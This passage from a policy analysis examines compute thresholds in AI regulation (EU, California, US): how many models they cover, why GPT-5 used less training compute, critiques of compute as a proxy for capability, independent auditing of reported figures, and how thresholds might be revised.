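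Nobody outside the companies can check this forecast's accuracy yet. Epoch's public list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025. It had two models above 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 became the third a few weeks later. Reaching the forecast's median would have required seven more in half a year. That is possible, but no run larger than Grok 4 is known, which is some evidence for the lower scenario, in which investment in the largest runs levels off.

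But all three scenarios reach at least 60 models by 2030, so even in the pessimistic one the threshold would cover more than a handful. The 10^25 threshold already did so before the EU duties began. When Bertuzzi predicted in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, Epoch's worldwide count had been above 30 for almost a year.

### Newer models that used less

Developers do not always use more compute to train a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had previously used around 100 times more compute for each numbered generation, which would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 operations.

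The explanation is that developers changed how they divide compute between two stages of training. Until 2024 most spent about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as on post-training, the later stage that shapes how it behaves. Around September 2024 they found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason step by step. Epoch estimates that this cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly ten times. In its illustration, performance that had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now took $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI was in a hurry because of its competitors, and doing a lot of post-training on a smaller model was quicker than repeating the work on a very large one.

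Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25, so the EU threshold of 10^25 covered those models and the American and Californian threshold of 10^26 missed them. The models above 10^26 were the largest but not necessarily the best. Transformer gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI pre-trained on more data than any other model, but which assessors did not find markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5.

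Whether a model crosses a threshold can be uncertain. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, inferred from test scores. In its newsletter, Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, which would suggest a run well above 10^26. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of California's 10^26 threshold.

Epoch thinks the dip is temporary. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast (tenfold every four months, by one estimate) that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and developers would then have to scale up the whole run again. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its compute to check this against.

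### Whether training compute still tracks capability

The dip is one instance of a more general objection. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that capability now comes increasingly from what happens after training. A model can answer better by reasoning at length, or by making many attempts and picking the best. It can do more if a developer connects it to tools and memory, and developers can compress strong models until they run on ordinary computers. None of this adds much to the training compute that the laws count. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that does much more computation for each answer. He gives no measurement, so the size of the gap is a guess, but few dispute that more computation per answer can reduce the training compute a capability needs.

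His conclusion that "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier is too strong if he means that the two are unrelated, because Epoch has estimated compute from test scores to within a factor of about two. But Epoch does not use that method on reasoning models such as o1, because the relationship may be different for them. His objection is therefore strongest for the newest models, which the laws are mainly about.

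Thresholds also miss most of a company's computing because they apply to single training runs. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. After stock-market listings by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai provided new evidence, Epoch AI extended the finding in a March 2026 headline in *Our latest work*, which said that final training runs account for a minority of research compute spending. With GPT-5, OpenAI's final run shrank, while Epoch estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

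Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and answer that compute is only a first filter. Ansari himself says that thresholds remain a useful pre-screen for models that might be highly capable, and that regulators need other tools afterwards. This is a good answer when a threshold covers too many models, because a provider in the EU can contest its classification with some paperwork on both sides. It is weaker when the threshold misses models that matter, because nobody looks at them unless the authority happens to notice. A first filter set somewhat too low therefore does less harm than one set too high, as long as the authority can deal with objections quickly.

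Adding a test of company size helps when training runs shrink. California uses revenue, and the two federal drafts described in the previous section also count spending on AI development. A spending test would have put OpenAI in the top class in 2025 however much compute it used to train GPT-5. But company-size tests don't identify which model to examine, so lawmakers have combined them with the 10^26 threshold.

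### Figures that nobody checks

All these tests except revenue depend on numbers the developer supplies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. It calls for independent auditors to have access to non-public information, including how a company allocates its compute. It defines four levels of assurance, the first of which roughly matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors rely less on the company's own statements, but they could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

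The second level might be enough for a compute figure. Cloud providers already record chip-hours and hardware for billing, and in his earlier paper on hardware Ansari rates using those records as possible today. The records don't cover companies that train on their own chips, which include some of the largest developers. A counter built into the chip would cover them. H100s already contain operation counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Counting from his April 2026 paper, wide deployment would come in late 2031 at the earliest, by which time the 10^26 threshold may cover hundreds of models.

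An unchecked compute figure matters little for a model at 50 times the threshold, because only a very large understatement would bring it below. It matters more for models near the threshold, where a small understatement is enough and where growth in the number of models adds the most new ones.

### Changing the number

No authority appears to have updated a compute threshold by early December 2026, although the Commission describes the EU's as under review.

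The Commission has the shortest route, since it can change the threshold by delegated act. Ansari points out that the AI Act sets no automatic formula for updating it. After the Commission adopts such an act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. At the trend rate of fivefold growth a year, the largest runs grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in those three to six months, and drafting and consultation add further months. The process is slow compared with that growth, but a single tenfold increase in the threshold would offset about 17 months of it.

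According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. That figure would restore the ratio of December 2023, when the threshold was a fifth of the largest known run, since a fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26. But only two of the 33 models on Epoch's list have estimates above 10^26, and the higher threshold would have excluded most of the best models of the period, because their developers used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The legislators wanted to cover models that match the most advanced ones in capability, and a threshold that follows the largest runs does not do that. This is a reasonable ground for the Commission to hesitate, though the experts and governments who have urged it to act could fairly reply that it should then publish its reasons or add a second criterion.

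California's route is slower because the legislature would have to pass a law to adopt the Department of Technology's recommended changes. Even if the department makes its recommendations on time, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after they are due and two years after SB 53 took effect. Under the 2023 US order, the Secretary of Commerce could have replaced the interim thresholds without a new law, but she never replaced the one for models, and BIS kept 10^26 in its proposal.

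### Delay, or different companies

The choice of threshold does not explain the long lead times. In the United States, putting a number in the order probably saved time, because BIS could send its survey without first consulting on one. The EU's threshold was in the text of the Act from the December 2023 agreement on, and the 603 days went to legal drafting and a transition period that legislators chose. The Commission's rules for counting compute came late, which left companies less time to prepare but did not change the date the obligations took effect.

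California comes closest to being an exception. Newsom had doubts about thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. An ordinary law signed that month would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, a year before SB 53 did. Doubts about the threshold may explain some of that delay, but SB 1047 also imposed much heavier duties, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

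The choice of threshold did affect who had to report. If the 2023 order had used 10^25, BIS could have required answers in January 2024 from the developers of four existing models, instead of relying on what it knew about companies' plans. If the EU had used 10^26, its duties would have begun on the same day in August 2025, but three known models would have exceeded the threshold instead of more than 30.
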